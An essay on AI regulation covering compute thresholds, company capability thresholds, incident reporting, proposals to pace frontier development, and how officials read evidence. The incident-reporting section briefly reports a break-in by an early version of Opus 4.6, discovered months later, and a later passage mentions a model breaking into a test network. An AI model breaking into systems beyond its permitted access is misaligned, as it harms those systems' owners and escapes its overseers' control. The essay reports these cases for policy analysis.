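President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first of these rules to set a compute threshold. It set a lower figure for models trained mainly on biological sequences, out of concern that a small, specialised model could be dangerous. The Secretary of Commerce could update the figures quickly, without asking Congress, but because the rule was an executive order, the next president could remove it in a day. Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden issued it, so the thresholds had little time to go out of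 date.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. The International AI Safety Report 2026 estimates that the amount needed for a fixed ability falls about threefold a year, within a range of twofold to sixfold. If it falls *r*-fold a year, an ability that took *C₀* operations at the start takes, after *t* years,

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

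The EU settled on 10²⁵ in late 2023, three years ago. The table shows how much computation the same ability would take now.

| Yearly fall | Operations needed after three years | Fraction of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 1/8 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ | 1/27 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²² | 1/216 |

On the central estimate, a developer could now match the models that worried legislators in 2023 using a twenty-seventh of the computation, and would have none of the duties unless the Commission designated its model. The EU would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models of that ability.

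France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold, and a trend also supported their position. The computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, including some that are no longer near the frontier. If that growth continued, a threshold that kept its position relative to the largest models would now be between 6.4 × 10²⁶ and 1.25 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly 1,700 to 3,400 times the 3.7 × 10²³ needed to keep covering the same ability.

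Whether the Commission should raise or lower the compute threshold depends on the threshold's purpose, so neither trend is enough to decide it. If the aim is to examine the newest and strongest models, whose abilities nobody yet understands, the threshold should rise. It should fall if the aim is to make everyone who builds a model with a particular dangerous ability take precautions. However, a lower threshold would also cover many harmless models, and an ability that was dangerous in 2023 may matter less once defenders have adapted. For this second aim, testing for the ability directly would be better than using a compute threshold.

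### Computation and ability

The ageing formula describes models that come to need less compute to train, but it does not cover improvements made after the main training run. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations in pretraining and another 10% in reinforcement learning. The total of 9.9 × 10²⁴ is just below the European threshold, even though the reinforcement learning may have made the model far more capable.

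Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe improvements that are not counted in the training total. One kind, which they call inference gain, comes from spending more computation on working out an answer. A new method of this kind let a model with about four billion adjustable values perform about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A law that counts only training computation treats a model the same however long it spends on an answer.

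Systems gain comes from the software around a model. Google's Big Sleep, for instance, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. Such software is cheap compared with pretraining, and people can copy it once they know how it works. Asset gain comes from something the developer never had, such as a government's secret data on weapons or undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pretraining computation would have. They concede that the effect of secret data is very hard to estimate.

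One objection is that the underlying model still limits what any of this can achieve. Most of the impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so regulators could still control the danger by regulating those models. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, reply that more people can reach a dangerous level of ability even if the highest level still requires a frontier model. They would keep the rules on models and add others. Their reply seems right for hacking, where openly available models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

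Legislators nevertheless had good reasons to use training computation. A developer knows the figure before training begins, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Outsiders can check the figure from the number of chips and how long they ran, without seeing the model's design. The two usual ways of estimating it generally agree to within a factor of two, and at the central rate a threshold ages by that much in less than eight months. A large training run is also expensive, so the threshold exempts most universities and small firms without a separate rule. Correcting a test's answer key could move a model across a limit on speech-recognition errors, but not across a compute threshold.

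*(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) treats the measure as a first filter that selects models for closer examination. A crude measure does limited damage in this role. If it selects a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary work, and an evaluation can show that the model is harmless. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error. The EU can partly remedy it by adding models by decision, but California's law does not grant this power.

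Regulators could also measure how many people use a model. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study for the Commission that suggests this. A fault in a model with 500 million users can do widespread harm even if the model is not especially capable. User numbers would help little against a secret training project or a single skilled attacker.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

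Several AI developers have adopted capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. These relate more directly to danger than a count of operations does, but somebody has to decide when a model has reached one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but the 2025 versions of their policies defined it very differently.

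| Company policy | Speed-up that crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate within one year |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "Critical" level | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Progress "substantially" faster than historical rates |

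A company whose rate of progress had doubled would be at Anthropic's threshold, far below OpenAI's, and possibly above Google DeepMind's. Anthropic defined its threshold most exactly. It estimated that the best model's effective training computation, meaning actual computation adjusted for better methods, grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Its threshold is two years of that growth in one year, which is 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

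Observers now disagree about whether Anthropic has reached this point. In its risk report, the company states that its models' effect on the pace of its research is in line with current trends. But METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025, which gives critics a reason to think the company has reached this point or is very close to it.

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times includes values below and above a doubling. METR also compared the past year with the period just before it, whereas the policy's baseline was 2018 to 2024. If progress had already sped up by early 2024, the speed-up over the policy's baseline would be larger than METR's figure.

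The two sides could even agree on the pace of progress and still disagree about whether the threshold had been met. Anthropic's threshold concerned the acceleration a model can cause, but the 2025 policy tested this by the overall rate of progress. Suppose the pace doubled and AI was responsible for half of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have risen to 1.5 times its old level, so AI multiplied it by only 2/1.5, or about 1.33. A critic could then correctly say that the pace of progress had doubled, and the company could correctly reply that its models had not doubled the speed of research.

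Anthropic also decides for itself whether the threshold has been crossed, and crossing it would oblige the company to adopt more expensive security. This does not show that its judgment is wrong, and METR's evidence does not settle the question. The sides would have to agree on a definition before the figures came in, because afterwards each could choose the one that favours it. The definition would have to specify the baseline, whether AI must be the cause, and who outside the company would judge.

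### Duties that need no trend

A developer can report an incident without knowing how fast AI is advancing. The EU requires reports without undue delay, and California generally requires them within 15 days of discovering an incident. New York requires them, from January, within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred. Casper and colleagues recommended process rules like these.

The main weakness of the American reporting deadlines is that they run only from the date the company discovers an incident. Anthropic did not discover the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 until August, so even a 72-hour deadline would have produced a report about seven months after the event. A company that searched its records less carefully would have had nothing to report, so a reporting rule works much better if companies are also required to search for incidents.

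Outside testing doesn't require a forecast either. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for third-party evaluators and a slower pace of development. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that Europe had written much of what he asked for into law in August 2025. But testing requires staff. If a thorough evaluation took six specialists two months, the Commission's 36 staff could complete 36 a year if they did nothing else. Tens of models, each with several versions a year, would be more than they could evaluate.

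In all three laws in the table, even these duties apply only to developers above the compute threshold, so a badly placed threshold still exempts some developers that should be covered. Legislators could reduce this problem by setting different thresholds for different duties. The threshold for reporting could be low, because reporting requires almost nothing of a company until something goes wrong. Outside evaluations use scarce staff, so their threshold could be higher and could change as frontier models advance.

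Governments can also regulate AI by how it is used. The AI Act, for example, classes tools that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, however much computation went into them. This is the right approach for a regulator deciding about one company's loan-scoring product, but it has also faced delays. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards on high-risk systems. This was one reason the EU postponed the rules for those systems, the last of which will not apply until August 2028.

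Another approach is to regulate the company as a whole, including its internal reporting channels, safety staff and decision-making. Goemans and colleagues think this helps companies notice risks that arise after training. They also warn that it can turn into box-ticking, favour established firms and do little about models that anyone can download.

### Proposals to limit the pace

None of these laws limits how fast companies may develop AI. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting such limits. The AI Futures Project responded on 5 August with proposals for the United States alone. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out four options, from the simplest to the most demanding.

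1. A temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on running models for customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power. A company might have to spend at least 70% on running models for outside customers and 25% on safety research. It would have to publish nearly all the code and results of that research, which would discourage it from using the 25% to advance capabilities.
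3. A limit on the AI that companies may use in their own AI research. For example, they could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company.

Lifland and colleagues would begin with the pause as a stopgap, then adopt either the minimum shares or the nine-month rule, and work towards the limit on risk. They think the government could start with little preparation, though preparing would make the rules cheaper and more effective. They also expect a domestic limit to slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies could imitate or steal would be less capable.

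The proposals depend on capability measures to different degrees. The minimum shares would leave only 5% of a company's computing power for unpublished work on capabilities. A company that had been using 50% for such work would have to cut it tenfold. But if its total computing power then tripled every year, the 5% share would equal the original amount after about 2.1 years. The government would therefore have to keep adjusting the shares. Lifland and colleagues would do this with an index such as Epoch's, preferably with some secret tests added.

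To enforce the nine-month rule, an auditor would have to determine which model a company's researchers were using and how old it was, but not how capable it was. The rule also becomes stricter automatically as progress speeds up. If time horizons double every seven months, the newest model's horizon is about 2.4 times as long as that of a model from nine months ago. If they double every 3.6 months, it is about 5.7 times as long.

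A limit on risk is closest to the goal, but risk is the hardest thing to measure. Lifland and colleagues give the example of allowing a company less than 1% existential risk a month. A company at that limit every month would impose a risk of about 11% over a year, which few voters would accept. Nobody can currently estimate such a risk to within one percentage point. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the assessments would be subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them.

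The first argument against adopting limits early is that a pause delays useful products and research from its first day, while its benefit depends on a danger that might arrive years later or take another form. Bommasani and colleagues' demand for strong evidence before "highly committal policy" applies most strongly to such limits. Limits can also backfire in the ways that Kaplan and Lorica described for a limit on training loss. If foreign developers depend less on American models than Lifland and colleagues believe, a domestic limit would mainly change which country leads.

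The compute thresholds support this case. If a government had capped training at 10²⁶ operations in 2023, companies could still have developed reasoning models by applying reinforcement learning to smaller models. The EU has also kept its threshold at 10²⁵ for three years, although the Act tells the Commission to update it and two of the largest member states asked for a change. This delay is tolerable when the threshold only determines who must file reports and evaluate models, but an equally outdated cap on training could block safe models while allowing dangerous ones.

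The opposing risk is that a government may need a limit at short notice and be unable to enforce it. Training auditors and learning to verify how companies use their computing power would take time, but this preparation costs far less than a pause and does not commit anyone to one. A legislature that did impose a limit could have it expire after, say, 12 months unless officials made a fresh case for it.

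## What officials need to understand, and how they use evidence

Most of these rules and proposals leave technical judgments to officials, such as which models below the EU's compute threshold deserve the same scrutiny as those above it. Calo doubted that granular measures would help officials much, but he had firm ideas about what would.

### Calo's case for expertise inside government

In his 2017 roadmap, Calo thought governments' real weakness in dealing with technology was a lack of expertise. A government without its own experts must either rely on what self-interested companies tell it or put off deciding. Calo called the common complaint that law moves too slowly for technology misguided. Some statutes do go out of date, such as the 1986 US law on the privacy of electronic communications. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, enforces a ban on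 unfair and deceptive practices that applies whatever technology a company uses.

He made the same argument in January 2018 in *Interrogatory Answers for Ryan Calo*, his written testimony to the Little Hoover Commission, which examines how California's government works. He advised the state to build expertise and hear from the people affected before it wrote new laws. He also wanted it to use its buying power and refuse any AI product whose risks it had not examined.

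Calo preferred to build expertise through a standing commission, which he had first proposed for the federal government in 2014 in Brookings' *The case for a federal robotics commission*. The paper opens with drivers who said their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves. The US road-safety agency could not tell whether the software was at fault, so it asked NASA, whose engineers cleared the software in 2011. Calo pointed out that NASA could not examine every car. Also in 2011, Nevada's legislators defined an autonomous vehicle so broadly that the law covered ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking, and they had to repeal it and write a new definition.

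The commission would start with a few engineers and computer scientists working with experts in law and policy. It would advise agencies, legislatures and courts, but would not make rules, at least at first. Calo told California that one commission would cost less than a separate team in every agency, and that technologists would find it a more interesting place to work.

Critics replied that much of this already existed. Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) complained that Calo had overlooked the National Robotics Initiative and two groups in Congress. Calo conceded that existing bodies could hold the expertise, but expected that spreading it among them would make less and less sense. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* doubted that such a body would remain advisory, given the record of other agencies. Calo's own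 paper partly supports this doubt, since he wanted the commission to be the core of an agency that could eventually regulate.

The Toyota and Nevada cases required different kinds of knowledge. Nevada's legislators needed only the high-level knowledge that ordinary cars already did some things without the driver. The Toyota investigation needed specialists who could examine the software in detail. Calo asks for both kinds in his roadmap, from "the ability to test claims in a laboratory" to a working understanding among lawmakers and judges. Such a laboratory will produce granular measures, so his doubt makes most sense as a view about what legislators need to read, not what their specialists should measure.

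### What a high-level grasp contains

The facts about AI worth teaching officials are those that would change a decision, and six seem to qualify.

1. Ability is uneven across tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle long programming tasks, but Kwa put its time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. An office that wants to buy an AI system should therefore test it on the office's own work.
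2. A failed test does not prove inability. The testers may have allowed too little time or supplied the wrong tools, and somebody else may succeed with the same model. An official whom a company asks to drop a safeguard, on the grounds that its model failed a test, should find out how hard the testers tried.
3. A system that usually works may not be good enough. One that decides 98% of benefit claims correctly still gets 200 wrong in every 10,000. This affects whether a department can stop having people check the results.
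4. Developers train a model's behaviour and do not write it line by line, so they often cannot correct a fault the way a programmer corrects an ordinary bug. Extra training can also raise a test score without curing the fault, as Anthropic found, so a regulator should retest on new cases before it accepts that a company has fixed one.
5. Developers hold information that outsiders lack, including unreleased models and records of use. Calo warned that a few companies would have both the best data and a monopoly on analysing it, and that they would cite their customers' privacy as a reason not to share. A government has to decide whether to write rights of access into its laws and contracts.
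6. A product can change after a regulator approves it, because the company can replace the model or add new tools under the same name. This affects how long an approval should last.

An official can use all six without remembering any test scores. But specialists established several of them through detailed measurement, including the large gap in AI capability between software work and using a computer through its screen.

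A high-level grasp also goes out of date, as Calo's own shows. In 2017 he cited a mainstream view among AI researchers that nobody would understand for hundreds of years how to build a machine that could form an intent to harm. He thought attention to such fears would distract policymakers from harms that AI was already doing. He took malicious use more seriously, but thought the path from there to a threat to humanity was narrow and "for now the stuff of graphic novels". Nine years later, an AI model could break into a hardened test network for $168. That does not make it a threat to humanity, and Calo had accepted that even a remote chance of catastrophe deserved some attention. But he made his judgement only "for now", so somebody needs to check whether it still holds.

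Officials can use a rough trend to decide how often to do this. The models described in a year-old briefing would have about a third of the current time horizon if horizons double every seven months, and about a tenth if they double every 3.6 months.

### Deference to technologists

Some people who study AI policy worry that governments listen to technologists too much. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023) counted 22 technologists, computer scientists and Silicon Valley executives among the 26 members of the White House's advisory committee on AI. He is himself a computer scientist and thinks his colleagues cannot speak with authority about copyright, education or the labour market.

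Mittelsteadt's main example is a task force that planned a public supply of computing power and data for AI researchers. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. They wrote a 104-page report detailing how to run the service, but by his count they spent only two paragraphs on the problem the service was meant to solve. He argues that economists would have asked whether the cost of computing kept newcomers out, and he cites market research showing that in most cases it did not. That finding cannot apply to the largest models, which most universities cannot afford to train. But he is right that the task force should have examined the question before designing a solution.

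Mittelsteadt also accepts that agencies have too few technical staff. He cites a survey in which 87% of federal leaders said their agencies had significant gaps in AI resources, and half of agencies said that a lack of expertise had caused earlier AI projects to fail. Both complaints can be true, because technologists can fill the advisory committees while the office that buys software has none. Calo's commission would partly avoid the imbalance by mixing engineers with lawyers. Mittelsteadt would also train existing officials, and mentions a State Department scheme that assigns diplomats to study one technology for several years.

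Narayanan and Kapoor think both sides expect too much of politicians. In *Tech policy is only frustrating 90% of the time* (2024), they write that a politician's job is not to be a subject expert. Legislators leave the details to their staff, many of whom are experts, and agencies such as the FTC employ technologists, though too few. Governments already manage health and nuclear policy this way. Narayanan and Kapoor add that policy need not move as fast as technology, because it is concerned with technology's effects on people. Narayanan told Princeton Engineering that tech policy often regulates people's behaviour around a technology, so governments need social and legal knowledge too. On a Carnegie India podcast, Kapoor urged policymakers to look beyond benchmark scores and work with experts in each field to measure AI's real effects.

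Access to experts helps less than this implies, because an official must first realise that there is something to ask. Nevada's legislators could have asked a car engineer about their definition, but only if they had suspected it was too broad. Officials must also choose between experts who disagree, as Pachocki and Kaplan do about limits on training loss. Knowing the six facts above would help a minister to ask what each man's evidence leaves out and whether anyone outside his company has checked it, but would not be enough for her to decide which man is right.

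### The evidence that reaches regulators

When US federal agencies plan a rule, they usually invite the public to comment. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the evidence people submit in these comments. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal consultations about AI, removed short comments and mass mailings, and used a language model to extract the citations from the remaining 2,664.

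Tran and colleagues found that, in comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and trade associations cited 1.7 times as many. They had expected instead that companies might swamp regulators with technical material. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

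The finding does not show that companies have little influence. Tran and colleagues note that companies can also exert influence through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress. A company's most valuable evidence may be its own unpublished data, which would not appear in a count of citations. A citation also does not necessarily affect policy. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

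About 42% of the research articles that commenters cited were preprints, papers that other scientists had not yet formally reviewed. Commenters of every kind used them, probably because AI research moves quickly and preprints are free to read. An agency therefore needs staff who can judge the quality of a paper for themselves. More than half of the commenters whose citations the study could trace also cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of these self-citations.

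Evidence also has to catch an official's attention. In late 2021, two researchers at Purdue University sent each of about 7,300 state legislators one of six emails about AI, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports their conclusion that stories mattered as much as expert information. Such an invitation can test what interests legislators, but not whether they understand the evidence or act on it.

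### How officials revise their beliefs

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested how well people in government interpret results. Vivalt and Coville recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid-agency staff. Each participant estimated how much a hypothetical programme would raise school enrolment and assigned probabilities to the possible answers. Vivalt and Coville then showed participants new results, better or worse than they had expected, with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none, and asked for a new estimate.

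They compared the answers with a standard formula for combining an old estimate with a new result:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

k = u² / (u² + v²)

Here *u* and *v* are the uncertainties of the old estimate and the new result, expressed as standard deviations. The less certain the new result is, the smaller *k* should be.

Suppose an official thinks that the best AI model has a time horizon of four hours, with an uncertainty of one doubling. A new test gives 16 hours, which is two doublings higher. The table shows how far she should move her estimate toward the new result, and what happens if she ignores the test's uncertainty and always moves halfway.

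| Uncertainty of the test | Correct *k* | Correct new estimate | Estimate if she always goes halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a doubling | 0.8 | About 12 hours | 8 hours |
| Two doublings | 0.2 | About 5 hours | 8 hours |

An official who neglects the margin of error learns too little from a precise test and too much from an imprecise one. Vivalt and Coville's participants tended to do this, and they also responded more to good news than to bad. Together, these biases could lead them to expect almost 10% more from a programme than the formula would justify, and to give a range of likely effects that was 31% too narrow.

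Policymakers were initially more optimistic and confident about the programmes than researchers, although they knew less about them. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how they handled new results, so hiring researchers would not be enough to remove these biases. Changing the presentation helped more, because participants took better account of precision when they saw the sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval.

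*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) studied how elected leaders respond to research, including what they do afterwards. In the first experiment, 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, could pay with lottery tickets from the experimenters to learn the result of a study on early-childhood programmes. They offered the equivalent of about $36 on average, and more for large studies. About a quarter did not change their estimate after seeing a result. On average, the officials gave no more weight to studies from developing countries than to studies from the United States, although conditions in developing countries may be closer to Brazil's. Overlooking such differences would be harmful with AI, where a result from one kind of work may not apply to another.

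Unlike Vivalt and Coville, Hjort and colleagues found little sign that good news swayed people more than bad news. But their estimates were imprecise, so the two studies do not clearly conflict. Such a bias would also be hard to predict for AI, since a rapid rise in capability may be good news to an industry minister and bad news to a security official.

In the second experiment, Hjort and colleagues invited a random half of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute talk on research showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities whose mayors were not invited were sending such letters. Attending the talk raised the chance that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised the chance by about four points.

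This is good evidence that research can change policy, because the researchers assigned the invitations at random and recorded what municipalities did. But reminder letters are cheap and simple, and the talk included exact instructions for mayors, which a chart of AI progress lacks. Neither team showed its participants data about AI, and officials might treat a forecast about a new technology quite differently from a study of tax letters.

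### How people misread the time-horizon chart

METR's chart of time horizons is an example of a measure that reaches more people than its caveats do. Nine months after the original paper appeared, Kwa wrote for METR that many people overstated the measure's precision and drew conclusions the evidence did not support. The table lists some of the misreadings he corrected.

| Misreading | Correction |
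|---|---|
| A model with a 12-hour horizon can work alone for 12 hours. | It succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. It usually works much faster than a person. |
| An employer can hand over any task shorter than the horizon. | Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. |
| Doubling the horizon doubles the amount of work that AI can take over. | The model may fail in more complex ways, which take people longer to put right. |
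| A model with a three-year horizon could do someone's job for three years. | METR's tasks involved no exchanges with a manager or colleagues, so they cannot show this. |

A labour minister who hears that a model has an eight-hour horizon could wrongly conclude that it can replace a day's work. If the model succeeds half the time, checking each result takes two hours and staff redo every failure from scratch, staff still spend an average of 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 hours on each eight-hour task, so the model saves a quarter of the labour. The minister also can't tell from the chart when the model will be reliable enough to use unchecked. Kwa estimates that measuring a horizon at 99% success would take about 300 very different tasks of each length, and METR's enlarged set had 228 in all.

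The unit makes the first mistake easy, because an hour normally measures how long somebody works, and here it measures how hard a task is. The central estimate is also easier to repeat than the interval, so people could quote the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 without mentioning how wide its interval was. Even reporting the interval may have made little difference, if officials neglect intervals as Vivalt and Coville's participants did. Investors and safety campaigners can both make a stronger case with the dramatic reading, so neither group has much reason to correct it.

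A briefing could apply Vivalt and Coville's finding about sample sizes by reporting that METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. A minister may learn more from that than from a confidence interval. A fuller version might read: "On self-contained programming tasks that take an expert about 12 hours, this model succeeds roughly half the time. The testers had few tasks that long, so the figure is uncertain. The growth over several years is better established."

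### Specialists and officials

Governments have divided this work in different ways. Britain's AISI builds tests such as Zero Energy and reports the results, and ministers decide what to do about them. In the United States, NIST measures systems and writes technical standards, while Congress and other agencies make the rules. AISI and NIST both resemble the advisory body Calo had in mind. The EU's AI Office both measures systems and enforces rules.

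Each arrangement has a drawback. An advisory body without legal powers depends on companies' goodwill to see anything they have not released. An enforcer can demand access, but companies will be more guarded with a body that may fine them. Its small staff must also both understand the models and build legal cases. Outside evaluators can see a great deal when companies admit them, but METR, for example, could not publish much of what it learned at Anthropic.

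No government team could read all the research. The NeurIPS conference received more than 25,000 papers in 2025, according to Bommasani. He distinguishes between producing evidence, drawing it together, and establishing what scientists agree on. He thinks the International AI Safety Report draws evidence together well, but that nobody establishes what scientists agree on for AI policy. In public health, reviewers grade the strength of evidence on a common scale. Climate scientists on the UN's panel use fixed terms for uncertainty, each tied to a range of probabilities, so that the summary ministers read still includes the doubts. AI specialists could do the same without waiting for a new institution.

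These arrangements don't fully separate measuring from deciding, because specialists make value judgments when they design a test. Suppose a benefits agency receives 9,000 valid claims and 1,000 invalid ones, and specialists compare two AI tools for deciding them.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims it refuses | 180 | 90 |
| Invalid claims it pays | 50 | 200 |
| Total errors | 230 | 290 |

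Specialists who rank the tools by accuracy will recommend A (97.7%) over B (97.1%). A minister who thinks it worse to refuse someone in need than to pay someone who does not qualify may prefer B, which refuses half as many valid claims. If she sees only these accuracy figures, the specialists have made that choice for her, perhaps without noticing. She does not need to know how they tested the tools, but she should tell them before they start which kind of error matters more, and ask for separate figures for each.
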